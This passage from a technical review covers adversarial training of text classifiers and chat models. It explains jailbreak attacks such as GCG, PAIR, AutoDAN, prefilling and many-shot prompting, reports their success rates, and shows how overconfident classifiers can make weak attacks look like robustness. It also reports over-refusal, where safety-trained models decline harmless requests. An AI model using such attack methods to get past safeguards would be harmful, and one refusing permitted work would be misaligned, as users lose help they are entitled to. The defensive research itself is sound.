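PGD training with five steps reached only 26.3% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, barely above ordinary training. However, it ran for 10 epochs, which take about as long as the 30 that FAT ran for. After 10 epochs, FAT reached 37.8% on IMDB, and its results on the news articles and QNLI were within one percentage point of PGD training's. When Yang and colleagues ran both methods for 30 epochs on IMDB, the results were close, although PGD training took about three times as long. Most of FAT's advantage therefore comes from the extra epochs that its faster steps allow.

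Reusing the direction of the previous epoch's perturbation helped less. Removing it lowered accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 70.8% to 67.3%, but slightly improved results on the news articles against BERT-Attack and TextBugger.

Most of the BERT results for competing methods come from another paper, so differences in set-up may have widened FAT's lead. Yang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves for RoBERTa on IMDB, and FAT's lead was much smaller. Under TextFooler, FAT reached 74.4%, compared with 66.8% for TAVAT (which gives important words a larger perturbation budget), 49.4% for PGD training and 14.5% for ordinary training. TAVAT's BERT figure, taken from the other paper, was only 27.6%.

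FAT also produced more robust models than ASCC, which mixes the embeddings of synonyms. After about five hours of training RoBERTa on IMDB, accuracy under TextFooler was 30.9% with FAT and 2.3% with ASCC. After about ten hours, it was 74.4% with FAT and 51.9% with ASCC. The variants of FAT that reuse perturbations train faster but lose some robustness. For BERT on IMDB, Yang and colleagues (2024) reported that accuracy under TextFooler was 68.8% when training took 75% as long as FAT, and 64.0% when it took 67% as long. On the news articles, the loss was about two points in both cases.

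FAT protected better against some kinds of attack than others. GBDA, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose replacements, reduced an ordinary BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB to 0.4%, compared with 46.8% for one trained with FAT. Against MAYA, which also rephrases whole sentences, FAT raised accuracy only from 4.3% to 8.8%. This may be because the small shifts FAT makes to individual embeddings have little in common with a rewritten sentence.

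Yang and colleagues show that embedding-level training can achieve more than its weak results after a few epochs suggest. They did not train a classifier on adversarial text, so their results do not measure what share of its robustness a classifier keeps.

This may explain the modest gains that Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, found for PGD training, FreeLB and TAVAT. They tested all three methods on BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and a newer model, BGE-M3, using four datasets of single sentences and sentence pairs. Across these 48 combinations, accuracy under the TextFooler attack changed by between −4.6 and +9.2 percentage points relative to ordinary training. On short film reviews, for example, PGD training raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 12.9% but lowered DeBERTa's from 9.9% to 5.4%.

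Wang and Lin trained for only four epochs. They allowed perturbations up to length 1 but used five steps of size 0.03. If each step has that length, as in FreeLB's formula, the search can move at most 0.15 from its starting point and never gets near the limit.

FreeLB's time savings over PGD varied more between datasets than one would expect from the number of passes. Training RoBERTa with PGD took 6.3 times as long as ordinary training on single sentences and 10.2 times as long on a small set of paraphrases. FreeLB took 2.6 times as long on the single sentences and 3.1 times as long on the paraphrases.

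### Overconfidence that hides adversarial examples

The most robust classifiers in Wang and Lin's benchmark were trained without perturbations. Wang and Lin instead divided the classifiers' output scores during training by a number called the temperature, as Raina and colleagues had proposed. With a temperature of 10, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler on the short film reviews rose from 9.9% to 47.8%, with almost no extra training time. Part of this gain may be an artefact, because the temperature also affects how well an attack can search.

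For a classifier with two labels, let z be the gap between their scores and T the temperature. The confidence in the higher-scoring label is

1 / (1 + exp(−z/T))

Suppose a review has a gap of 2. One replacement reduces it to 1.8 and another reduces it to 1. With T = 1, the first replacement lowers confidence from 88% to 86% and the second lowers it to 73%, so the attack keeps the second and continues from there. With T = 0.01, all three confidences round to exactly 100% at standard computer precision, so the attack cannot use them to compare the replacements. Changing T does not change the gaps or the predicted labels.

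Raina and colleagues' deliberately rescaled classifier, described earlier, worked this way. They found that training can also produce this overconfidence by accident. One cause is gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients used to update the weights and is part of DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image recognition. DeBERTa trained with DDi-AT was on average 99.97% confident on clean reviews, compared with 97.08% after ordinary training. Under TextFooler attacks, its accuracy was 56.5%, while the ordinary classifier's was 17.8%.

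To test whether this robustness was real, Raina and colleagues took the attacker's side:

1. Use labelled clean texts to find the temperature at which the classifier's confidence best matches its actual accuracy.
2. Attack a copy of the classifier that uses this temperature.
3. Give the resulting adversarial texts to the original classifier.

Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 56.5% to 18.4% for DDi-AT, from 58.0% to 17.7% for PGD training with gradient normalisation, and from 54.3% to 15.1% for ASCC with normalisation. Even ordinary training with normalisation had appeared robust, at 47.2%, but its accuracy fell to 18.8%.

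This simple correction worked less well on classifiers with extremely low confidence. For those classifiers, Raina and colleagues searched directly for the temperature that made an attack most successful. Under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, accuracy was 32.2% without a correction, 31.5% with the simple correction and 22.0% with the direct search. An evaluation that tries only one temperature can therefore still overstate robustness.

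Raina and colleagues' experiments also allow a comparison of the two kinds of training after the correction. The text-level method adds DeepWordBug examples, generated once against an ordinary classifier. PWWS is another word-substitution attack. The attack success rates below are calculated from the accuracies reported for classifiers trained with gradient normalisation, and the shares use unrounded values.

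| Attack | Ordinary training | Text-level (DeepWordBug) | Embedding-level (PGD) | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 63.4% | 60.1% | 61.9% | 45% |
| TextFooler | 78.8% | 74.3% | 80.0% | −27% |
| PWWS | 75.9% | 70.0% | 71.6% | 74% |
| DeepWordBug | 76.2% | 57.0% | 70.9% | 27% |

Text-level training greatly reduced attack success only in the DeepWordBug row, where training and testing used the same attack. In the other three rows, it reduced attack success by six points or less, so normal variation between training runs could change the shares considerably.

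The correction also affects how to interpret Wang and Lin's result for temperature. Training with a high temperature pushes the output scores further apart, so the classifier becomes overconfident if it doesn't divide them by the temperature at test time. Raina and colleagues trained DeBERTa with a temperature of 200 on the same reviews and corrected for this overconfidence before attacking. Accuracy under TextFooler rose 8 points, from 18.8% to 26.8%, compared with 38 points in Wang and Lin's experiment. Wang and Lin used a different version of DeBERTa and a different temperature, but they describe running the attacks with default settings and do not mention a correction. Much of the difference could therefore come from failed attack searches.

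The same question applies to FAT, because thirty epochs of training may make a classifier more confident, and Yang and colleagues do not report attacks with a corrected temperature. TextFooler needed an average of 2,574 queries per IMDB review against FAT, compared with 1,533 against ordinary BERT. This could reflect greater robustness, but the search would also take longer if the classifier's confidence scores no longer guided the attack.

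### Perturbations that barely change the encoder

Looking only at the loss is a second way to misjudge embedding-level training. BERT has an encoder, which turns each token and its context into a list of numbers, and a small output layer, which turns those numbers into a label. If the numbers lie close to the boundary between two labels, a tiny change in them can reverse the prediction. A perturbation can therefore raise the loss sharply while barely changing the encoder's output, and training on it may adjust the output layer to handle such changes without making the encoder more stable.

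Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, looked for this effect in BERT on four tasks. They recorded the loss under perturbation. They also computed the cosine similarity between the encoder's outputs for each token before and after perturbation, and took the lowest value in each text. A lower value means that the perturbation changed the encoder's output more.

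PGD perturbations gave the highest loss on all four tasks. They disturbed the encoder strongly on sentiment classification and a sentence-pair task, where training on them raised accuracy by 1.2 and 0.9 percentage points. They disturbed it only slightly more than random noise did on a test of dialogue comprehension, and no more than noise did on HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, where training on them lowered accuracy from 39.4% to 36.0%.

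Their method, CreAT, changes what the perturbation tries to achieve. It maximises

D[y, p(x + δ)] − τ · S[h(x), h(x + δ)]

within the usual radius. D measures how far the prediction p is from the correct label y, h is the encoder's output, and S is the cosine similarity. The setting τ determines how much weight goes to disturbing the encoder, and τ = 0 gives ordinary PGD training. Suppose one perturbation has D = 1.2 and S = 0.98, and another has D = 1.0 and S = 0.60. PGD training prefers the first. With τ = 1, the values are 0.22 and 0.40, so CreAT prefers the second.

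On five harder tasks, including HellaSWAG and reading comprehension, CreAT raised BERT's average score from 56.3 to 58.3. FreeLB reached 56.4, SMART 56.2 and PGD training 55.5. The improvement supports the idea that disturbing the encoder matters, but these tasks are too few to establish that weak disturbance caused the poor results. The scores measure accuracy on ordinary text, not robustness to attacks.

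Wu and colleagues measured robustness on AdvGLUE, a set of language tasks with altered words and sentences and examples that people wrote to mislead models. They continued BERT's general training on a large body of text with CreAT, then trained it on each task. BERT's average score rose from 35.4% to 39.1%. FreeLB reached 37.6%, and the same amount of extra general training without perturbations reached 36.4%, so the perturbations account for 2.7 of the 3.7 points. The extra training took a lot of compute, about 30 hours on 16 GPUs.

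For a large version of DeBERTa, the average rose from 59.1% to 61.1%, but accuracy on one of the sentence-pair tasks fell from 78.9% to 72.0%. AdvGLUE's altered texts are also fixed in advance, like the old TextFooler examples in Yoo and Qi's test, so accuracy on them may overstate robustness to an attacker who searches directly for texts that fool the CreAT models.

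## Embedding-level training of chat models

Xhonneux and colleagues adapted embedding-level training to chat models with two methods, CAT (continuous adversarial training) and CAPO (continuous adversarial preference optimisation). Both shift the embeddings of a harmful request so that the model is more likely to comply, then train the model to refuse the shifted request. The methods differ in how they keep the model useful for ordinary requests.

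### Ten steps toward a harmful answer

Each adversarial example in CAT starts from a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." With the weights held fixed, the inner loop repeats this step ten times:

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

Here p(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability of the harmful answer given the perturbed request, and α is the step size. The perturbation δ shifts each token's embedding separately, by a distance of at most ε. The radius ε is a fraction of the average length of the model's embeddings, between 0.05 and 0.075 for the models with 7 billion weights. The ten steps take 20 passes, compared with 2,570 to improve one R2D2 prompt.

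The weight update then lowers

−0.5 · log p(y | x + δ) + 0.5 · log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

where x′ is an ordinary request and y′ is a good answer to it. The first two terms are those introduced earlier for chat models, and the third preserves usefulness. In early experiments, the second term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. CAT therefore almost stops training on the first term once it falls below 0.5, and on the second once it falls below −5. If the terms are averages per token, as is usual, these values correspond to typical token probabilities of 61% in the refusal and 0.7% in the harmful answer.

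A batch contains 56 ordinary conversations and 8 harmful requests. Each conversation takes one forward pass, and each harmful request takes ten for the perturbation and two for the answers:

56 + 8 × (10 + 2) = 152

The batch takes as many backward passes as forward passes. Without perturbations it would take 72 of each, so finding the perturbations roughly doubles the computation. To save memory, Xhonneux and colleagues store the model's weights at low precision and train only small added matrices (LoRA).

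### A preference loss tied to the original model

CAPO finds perturbations in the same way but uses no ordinary conversations. It adapts a loss from preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Let p₀ be the original model's probabilities and define

h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

Training lowers (h − 1/(2β))², so with β = 0.25 the target for h is 2. At this target, the trained model's odds of giving the refusal rather than the harmful answer under attack are e² ≈ 7.4 times the original model's odds on the unperturbed request.

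Suppose the original model gives the refusal a log probability of −3 and the harmful answer −10. Under attack, the current model gives them −12 and −4. Then h = (−12 + 3) − (−4 + 10) = −15, and the loss is (−15 − 2)² = 289. If training changes the two values to −2 and −11, h is 2 and the loss is zero. Lowering the harmful answer's value further, to −20, would make h 11 and raise the loss to 81, so CAPO needs no cut-offs to stop training from going too far.

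The original model always receives the unperturbed request. When Xhonneux and colleagues perturbed its input too, training became unstable. The loss compares the trained model with the original only on harmful requests, so it does not directly protect the answers to ordinary ones.

### Results on five models

The training requests came from HarmBench, and the tests used 40 other requests from it. The attacks were GCG, which searches over tokens; PAIR, which rewrites prompts; and AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table shows attack success rates before and after training. MT-Bench scores conversation quality out of ten.

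| Model and weights | Method | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | CAT | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | CAPO | 70% → 17.5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 12.5% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8 billion | CAT | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Phi-3-Mini, 3.8 billion | CAPO | 25% → 0% | 12.5% → 0% | 40% → 0% | 8.1 → 7.5 |
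| Mistral, 7 billion | CAT | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr, 7 billion | CAT | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | CAT | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

(The published table labels the trained Zephyr model as CAPO, but Xhonneux and colleagues applied CAPO only to the two smaller models, so the label is probably a mistake.)

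Averaged over the five models, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 60% to 7.5% and AutoDAN's from 32% to 1.5%. These two attacks search for text in very different ways, and CAT protected the models against both without generating any adversarial text during training. PAIR's average success rate fell much less, from 49% to 28.5%, and CAT barely helped Mistral and Phi-3-Mini against it.

The test set has only 40 requests, so each one counts for 2.5 percentage points. An attack that never succeeds on them could still have a true success rate of about 7%. The drops of 50 points or more are far too large to be chance, but CAT and CAPO differ by only a few requests on Gemma.

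Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the perturbations were responsible for CAPO's robustness gain by training Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with CAPO's loss but no perturbations. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request in each case. With perturbations, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 points on Phi-3-Mini. A different preference loss without perturbations did no better. Training on the harmful requests and refusals alone therefore explains almost none of CAPO's gain against GCG. They did not run this control for CAT or for the other two attacks.

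CAPO may need fewer than ten steps. A version with one step, whose size equals the radius, reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, to 7.5%. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell by 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the ten-step version. One-step CAPO needs three forward and three backward passes per example instead of twelve of each, which cuts the computation to a quarter. These results cover one small model and one attack.

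### The correlation of 0.99

Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075) between the losses that models reach under embedding attacks and under text attacks. If robustness to embedding perturbations does predict robustness to text attacks, developers could test a model with a few gradient steps.

The correlation of 0.99 and p-value of 0.0075 imply that the correlation was computed from four models. With four points, the two-sided p-value is exactly 1 − r, so a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to r = 0.9925. With seven points, a correlation of 0.99 would have a p-value of about 0.00002. Xhonneux and colleagues mention seven versions of Gemma in a neighbouring experiment, so the correlation may cover only some of them. With four points, a standard 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to almost 1.

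The models in the comparison are also all versions of Gemma with 2 billion weights, trained with CAPO at different settings. Across such settings, the results ranged from very robust models with no general ability to models less robust than the original. A model that has lost the ability to answer anything gives every harmful answer a low probability, whether the attack uses embeddings or text, and a few such models alone could produce a strong correlation. The result supports a link between the two kinds of robustness within one training method, but it does not establish that an embedding attack can replace a text attack when testing a different model. The PAIR results for Mistral show that a model can resist GCG and remain vulnerable to other prompts.

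Xhonneux and colleagues also checked whether training had only stopped the attack's search from working, a concern raised earlier for classifiers. When they removed the limit on the perturbation's size, gradient steps made every trained model give the harmful answers. The gradients were therefore still usable, so a failed search doesn't explain why the models resisted perturbations within the radius. An attacker who can edit the embeddings directly can still make the models give harmful answers.

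### Usefulness tests that hid refusals

A chat model receives each message inside a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Safety tests normally use the template, while common tests of ability such as MMLU do not. A model can therefore learn to refuse almost all requests that arrive in the template and still score well on MMLU.

Adversarially trained models can also learn to recognise the style of harmful requests. Most requests in HarmBench are commands, such as "Give instructions for". Xhonneux and colleagues found that the Zephyr model trained with R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed to "Could you please tell me a story?" It also answered some harmful requests when they were worded politely.

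To measure this over-refusal, they wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of HarmBench's commands and sent them with the template. The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them, although its MMLU score of 61.7 was slightly above ordinary Zephyr's 60.3. The Zephyr model trained with embedding perturbations answered nearly all of them. CAT did worse on Phi-3-Mini, lowering the share answered from 97.5% to 65%, but the MMLU score by only about two points. CAPO kept the share at 90%.

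They then asked 5,700 MMLU questions with the template. The original models refused none. Zephyr refused 217 questions after CAT and 308 after R2D2, while the CAT versions of Gemma, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral each refused between 5 and 20. MT-Bench does use the template, but many of its requests differ in style from HarmBench's, so it can also miss the problem.

Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang found a greater loss of usefulness in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They had a judge model compare each chat model's answers to everyday requests with those of an older OpenAI model. After adjusting for length, the judge preferred Mistral's answers 91% of the time before CAT and 16% of the time afterwards. Fu and Wang had loosened the cut-offs to preserve usefulness, and with the original values the figure was 12%. In Xhonneux and colleagues'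 experiment, CAT had lowered Mistral's MMLU score by less than four points. The versions of Mistral and the training settings differed, but tests of knowledge such as MMLU clearly miss much of the damage training can do to a model's answers.

### Perturbing the hidden layers

Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network. A language model passes its embeddings through a series of layers, each of which produces a new list of numbers for every token. CAT perturbs the embeddings before the first layer, while latent training perturbs the lists between layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, divide the model into a first part f, which turns the text into hidden numbers, and a second part g, which turns those into an answer. The inner loop looks for

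min over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ)

where L(·, ŷ) is the loss on the harmful answer ŷ. The outer part then trains the model to refuse despite the shift.

Sheshadri and colleagues expected perturbing hidden layers to work better than training on inputs because hidden layers represent more abstract features. Two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words may produce similar values in these layers, so one perturbation could represent many texts. They also cite evidence that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, so a new attack could still elicit them.

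Earlier latent training was untargeted: the perturbation only had to make the desired answer less likely. Like CAT, the version by Sheshadri and colleagues instead targets a particular harmful answer. In their tests, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training against some attacks and much worse against others. They perturb only the prompt tokens, at four roughly evenly spaced layers (8, 16, 24 and 30 in Llama 2), with a separate limit on the perturbation at each layer.

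Their best method combines latent and embedding perturbations. Refusal training uses the same kind of harmful requests and safe answers without perturbations. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. AutoPrompt uses gradients to search for tokens, and a many-shot attack fills the prompt with example conversations.

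| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With both kinds of perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Refusal training alone accounts for 15.8 of the 18.8 points of improvement against GCG. In Xhonneux and colleagues' control, training without perturbations brought no improvement. The two studies use different models, data and losses, so the contribution of the perturbations depends on how well the rest of the training works. Against PAIR, refusal training reduced robustness, and only the perturbations improved it.

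These results do not separate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers from that of perturbing the embeddings, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not train Llama 3 with embedding perturbations alone. They did train Llama 2 that way, and perturbing the hidden layers as well gave the lowest attack success on average. Llama 2 answered 96.2% of harmless requests after training with both kinds of perturbation and 94.4% after training with embedding perturbations alone, a difference within the variation between training runs. Perturbing the hidden layers as well took no more passes, since one backward pass gives the gradients at every layer. Both methods needed nine times as many passes as refusal training.

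Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. To preserve its usefulness, Sheshadri and colleagues penalised changes in its predictions on ordinary conversations. This generally worked better than training on the conversations directly, as they did for Llama 2. The attack success rates may be too high because the judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, but people who tested the trained Llama 3 by hand still found prompts that worked.

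### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

CAT works against text attacks even though it trains on embeddings that no text can produce. Fu and Wang give an explanation for the simplified transformer used in the theory of suffix length. That transformer solves a regression problem using N worked examples in its prompt. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix W, which converts each input into an embedding.

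Training shifts the embedding of every worked example by up to ε. The later attack shifts the inputs themselves, before W converts them. It can change the last M examples by up to ρ each. The expected error under this attack is at most

O[ (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ] + O(1)

σ₁ to σ_d are the singular values of W after training, and σ_min is the smallest. They describe how much W stretches its input in each of d directions. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so increasing it lowers the bound, even though the attack takes place in a different space.

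Suppose W has two singular values, 1 and 2. The fraction is (1 + 16)/(1 + ε⁴), which is 17 without perturbations, 8.5 for ε = 1 and 1 for ε = 2. If both singular values were 1.5 instead, the fraction would be 2 even without perturbations, because the largest value would be smaller and the smallest larger.

The proof assumes that the model starts from a particular arrangement of weights, many of them zero, that training again minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, and that the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Fu and Wang connect the theory to real chat models by treating each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, so that looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying by W. Replacing one token with another changes this list by a fixed distance (√2), while the attacker in the theory can make arbitrarily small changes.

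A more serious problem is that the bound can fall because the model stops responding to its prompt. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model, predictions shrink towards zero as ε grows, if W stays the same. The constant term O(1) comes from the average squared size of the correct answers, which equals, apart from a factor of two, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Such a model is perfectly robust, but it is useless, like a chat model that refuses every request. The theory therefore shows that embedding perturbations can limit the damage from changes to the input, but not that the model remains accurate.

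Fu and Wang drew a practical suggestion from the role of the singular values. Their method, ER-CAT, adds the following penalty to CAT's loss, where σ̄ is the mean of the singular values of the embedding matrix:

β · [(σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²]

The penalty reduces the large values and raises the small ones. The tests used six models, 100 harmful requests and six attacks. The table shows results for two of the attacks and for the usefulness test, in which a judge compares answers to everyday requests. Each cell gives the result for the original model, then CAT, then ER-CAT.

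| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6%, 12.6%, 16.4% | 64.4%, 7.8%, 16.0% | 76.9%, 36.7%, 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6%, 7.4%, 7.6% | 56.0%, 12.2%, 16.2% | 91.0%, 15.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0%, 23.6%, 15.6% | 24.2%, 13.4%, 4.6% | 86.7%, 67.5%, 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2%, 3.4%, 2.4% | 41.8%, 5.0%, 3.8% | 86.0%, 45.7%, 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2%, 20.6%, 16.8% | 46.2%, 15.2%, 13.6% | 91.1%, 77.1%, 74.1% |
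| Gemma-2B | 41.8%, 18.0%, 16.0% | 21.0%, 4.4%, 3.6% | 64.0%, 41.8%, 40.4% |

ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral much more useful than CAT did, but somewhat less robust. It made Llama 2 more robust with almost no change in usefulness, but Llama 3.1 lost a further 16 points of usefulness. Training took 9% to 36% longer than with CAT.

The penalty may not be the cause of these differences, because ER-CAT also reduces the weight of the adversarial terms from 0.5 to 0.1. A lower weight would be expected to preserve usefulness and reduce robustness somewhat, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. Fu and Wang did not test the lower weight without the penalty. When they varied the penalty's strength β from 0.2 to 1, the spread of the singular values shrank slightly, but neither robustness nor usefulness changed consistently.

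Fu and Wang averaged their success rates over five responses to each prompt, which understates the risk from an attacker who can try again. When they instead counted a GCG prompt as successful if any of the five responses was harmful, the success rate against CAT-trained Vicuna rose from 12.6% to 31%.

### Giving more weight to hard examples

CAT and CAPO average the loss over all the harmful requests in a batch, so a few requests with a very high loss can disappear among many easy ones. WARDEN, by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the same perturbations but changes the average. It asks how high the loss could be if the mix of examples shifted towards the difficult ones, within a limit r on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original mix. This worst case can be computed by minimising

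λr + (λ + κ) · log { average of exp[Lᵢ / (λ + κ)] }

over a single number λ ≥ 0. Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, and κ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. When the model's weights are updated, each example counts in proportion to exp[Lᵢ / (λ + κ)].

For three examples with losses of 1, 2 and 5, ordinary averaging gives each a weight of 33%. If λ + κ is 20, the weights are 31%, 32% and 37%. If λ + κ is 2, they are 10%, 16% and 74%, so training concentrates on the request the model handles worst. WARDEN can learn λ along with the model's weights or solve for the best value at every update.

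Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on 40 HarmBench requests with four kinds of attack: direct requests, human-written prompts, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral, adding WARDEN to CAPO and solving for λ reduced the average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model still answered 95% of harmless requests, down from 97.5%. On Zephyr, the success rate fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so much of the extra robustness may be over-refusal.

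The gains over CAT were smaller. With λ solved at each update, the average attack success rate fell from 10.0% to 5.8% on Mistral, from 10.6% to 6.5% on Llama 2 and from 6.3% to 4.5% on Llama 3. Variation between training runs may explain differences of this size. A published CAT version of Llama 3 had a success rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.3% for the version Zhang and colleagues trained with the public code. Learning λ instead reduced Llama 3's rate to zero, but the model then refused 35% of harmless requests.

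WARDEN can make a model less robust if its weighting is poorly set. On Mistral with CAPO, one fixed value of λ gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than CAPO without WARDEN, and setting the limit r above about 0.1 also reduced robustness. WARDEN adds little computation because it needs no further passes through the model to find perturbations. Zhang and colleagues describe its total computation as comparable to that of CAT and CAPO.

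### Smaller updates and a pruned attacker

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the computation needed for latent training. They estimate that eight steps of the inner loop take about two-thirds of that computation. Their experiments use chatbot-type language models with an output layer that assigns labels, so the results concern classification and are not direct evidence about refusals.

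Their method trains very few weights. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds a correction to the hidden numbers h at one layer:

h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The matrix R selects a small number of directions, and the correction can change h only along them. W and b determine the new values. Across the models tested, training adjusts an average of 0.0118% of the weights.

The correction has to cover enough tokens, because the attacks in these experiments add a suffix and later layers pass information from one token to the next. When He and colleagues corrected only the last token of a film review, GCG succeeded against the smallest model 61% of the time, compared with 26% when they corrected the last 20 tokens.

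They also run the inner loop on a smaller copy of the model. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss, remove the 25% with the lowest scores, and use the reduced copy to find perturbations for the full model. This lowered the computation per update by about 20% but raised GCG's success rate on the smallest model from 26% to 33%. When they removed 25% of neurons at random instead, GCG succeeded 95% of the time, because perturbations that fooled the damaged copy no longer resembled those that would fool the full model. Removing the lowest-scoring 50% resulted in a success rate of 89%.

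The table compares the full method with standard latent training on IMDB reviews. Computation is in trillions of arithmetic operations per update.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, latent training | GCG, cheaper method | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 2% | 15% | 167.0 → 139.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 10% | 26% | 66.4 → 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 14% | 33% | 28.6 → 19.6 |

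The lower-compute method kept between 77% and 86% of the reduction in GCG's success that latent training achieved, and used 29.6% less computation on average. It did much worse against random strings of tokens on Qwen, where the attack succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% after standard latent training. Peak memory use fell by 57% to 74% and the time per update by 13% to 32%, so the method is most attractive to developers whose hardware lacks the memory for a full latent training run.

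## Where embedding-level training falls short and what adding text restores

CAT reduced GCG's success rate to 5% on most of the chat models in the previous section, but PAIR still succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Mistral. PAIR rewrites the request, which can move its embeddings much farther than a small perturbation does. Some researchers have therefore added text to embedding-level training, while others have gone back to training on text alone.

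### Perturbing paraphrases

CAT perturbs each harmful request as it appears in the training data. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, perturb paraphrases of the request as well. A language model writes each paraphrase using one of 40 persuasion strategies, chosen at random. It might present the request as part of a personal story or as safety research. MixAT then takes ten gradient steps from the embeddings of the paraphrase, so the inner loop covers the set

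{ x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

where x is the original request and ε is the perturbation radius. About half the batches start from paraphrases and the rest from the original requests.

Suppose a paraphrase is ten times CAT's perturbation radius away from the original request, so CAT cannot reach it. Training on the paraphrase without a perturbation covers only a single point, while MixAT covers a ball around it. Paraphrasing moves the search far from the original request with little compute, and the gradient steps then explore the area around the paraphrase.

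Dékány and colleagues tested the trained models on 40 HarmBench requests with seven kinds of attack. The table shows success rates on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. PAP is the method used to generate the training paraphrases, and TAP is similar to PAIR but tries several rewrites at once and drops the weak ones. The last row gives the worst-case attack success rate.

| Attack | Original model | CAT | Paraphrases alone | MixAT | MixAT with GCG prompts |
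|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 25% | 0% | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PAP | 45% | 30% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 47.5% | 47.5% | 15% | 2.5% | 5% |
| PAIR | 67.5% | 70% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| AutoDAN | 22.5% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 47.5% | 7.5% | 52.5% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| Human-written prompts | 82.5% | 5% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| At least one attack | 90% | 82.5% | 70% | 25% | 15% |

CAT and training on paraphrases alone left different weaknesses. CAT gave strong protection against GCG and the human-written prompts but none against TAP and PAIR. Training on paraphrases protected well against PAP and fairly well against TAP and PAIR, but GCG succeeded slightly more often than before training. Both worst-case attack success rates stayed high because an attacker who can try every method needs only one to work.

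Measured by the worst-case rate, with paraphrases as the text-level method, CAT's retained share on Llama 3 is 7.5/20, or about 38%. The share for a single attack can be very different, such as −6% for PAIR and 182% for the human-written prompts.

Text-level training with a token search also leaves gaps. R2D2 trains on GCG prompts, and GCG never succeeded against the Zephyr model trained this way. But PAP succeeded on 65% of requests, and the model's worst-case rate was 77.5%. The worst-case rate was 100% for the original Zephyr and 67.5% for the model trained with CAT, so CAT achieved 144% of R2D2's reduction. Both reductions are modest, so the 144% mostly reflects how little R2D2 helped against a varied attacker.

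### What the text and the perturbations each contribute

Dékány and colleagues trained Zephyr with different shares of batches starting from paraphrases. With none, which is CAT on MixAT's shorter training schedule, the worst-case attack success rate was 75%. With a tenth, it was 22.5%. Larger shares gave rates between 5% and 20% with no clear trend, so a small share of paraphrases provided most of the benefit.

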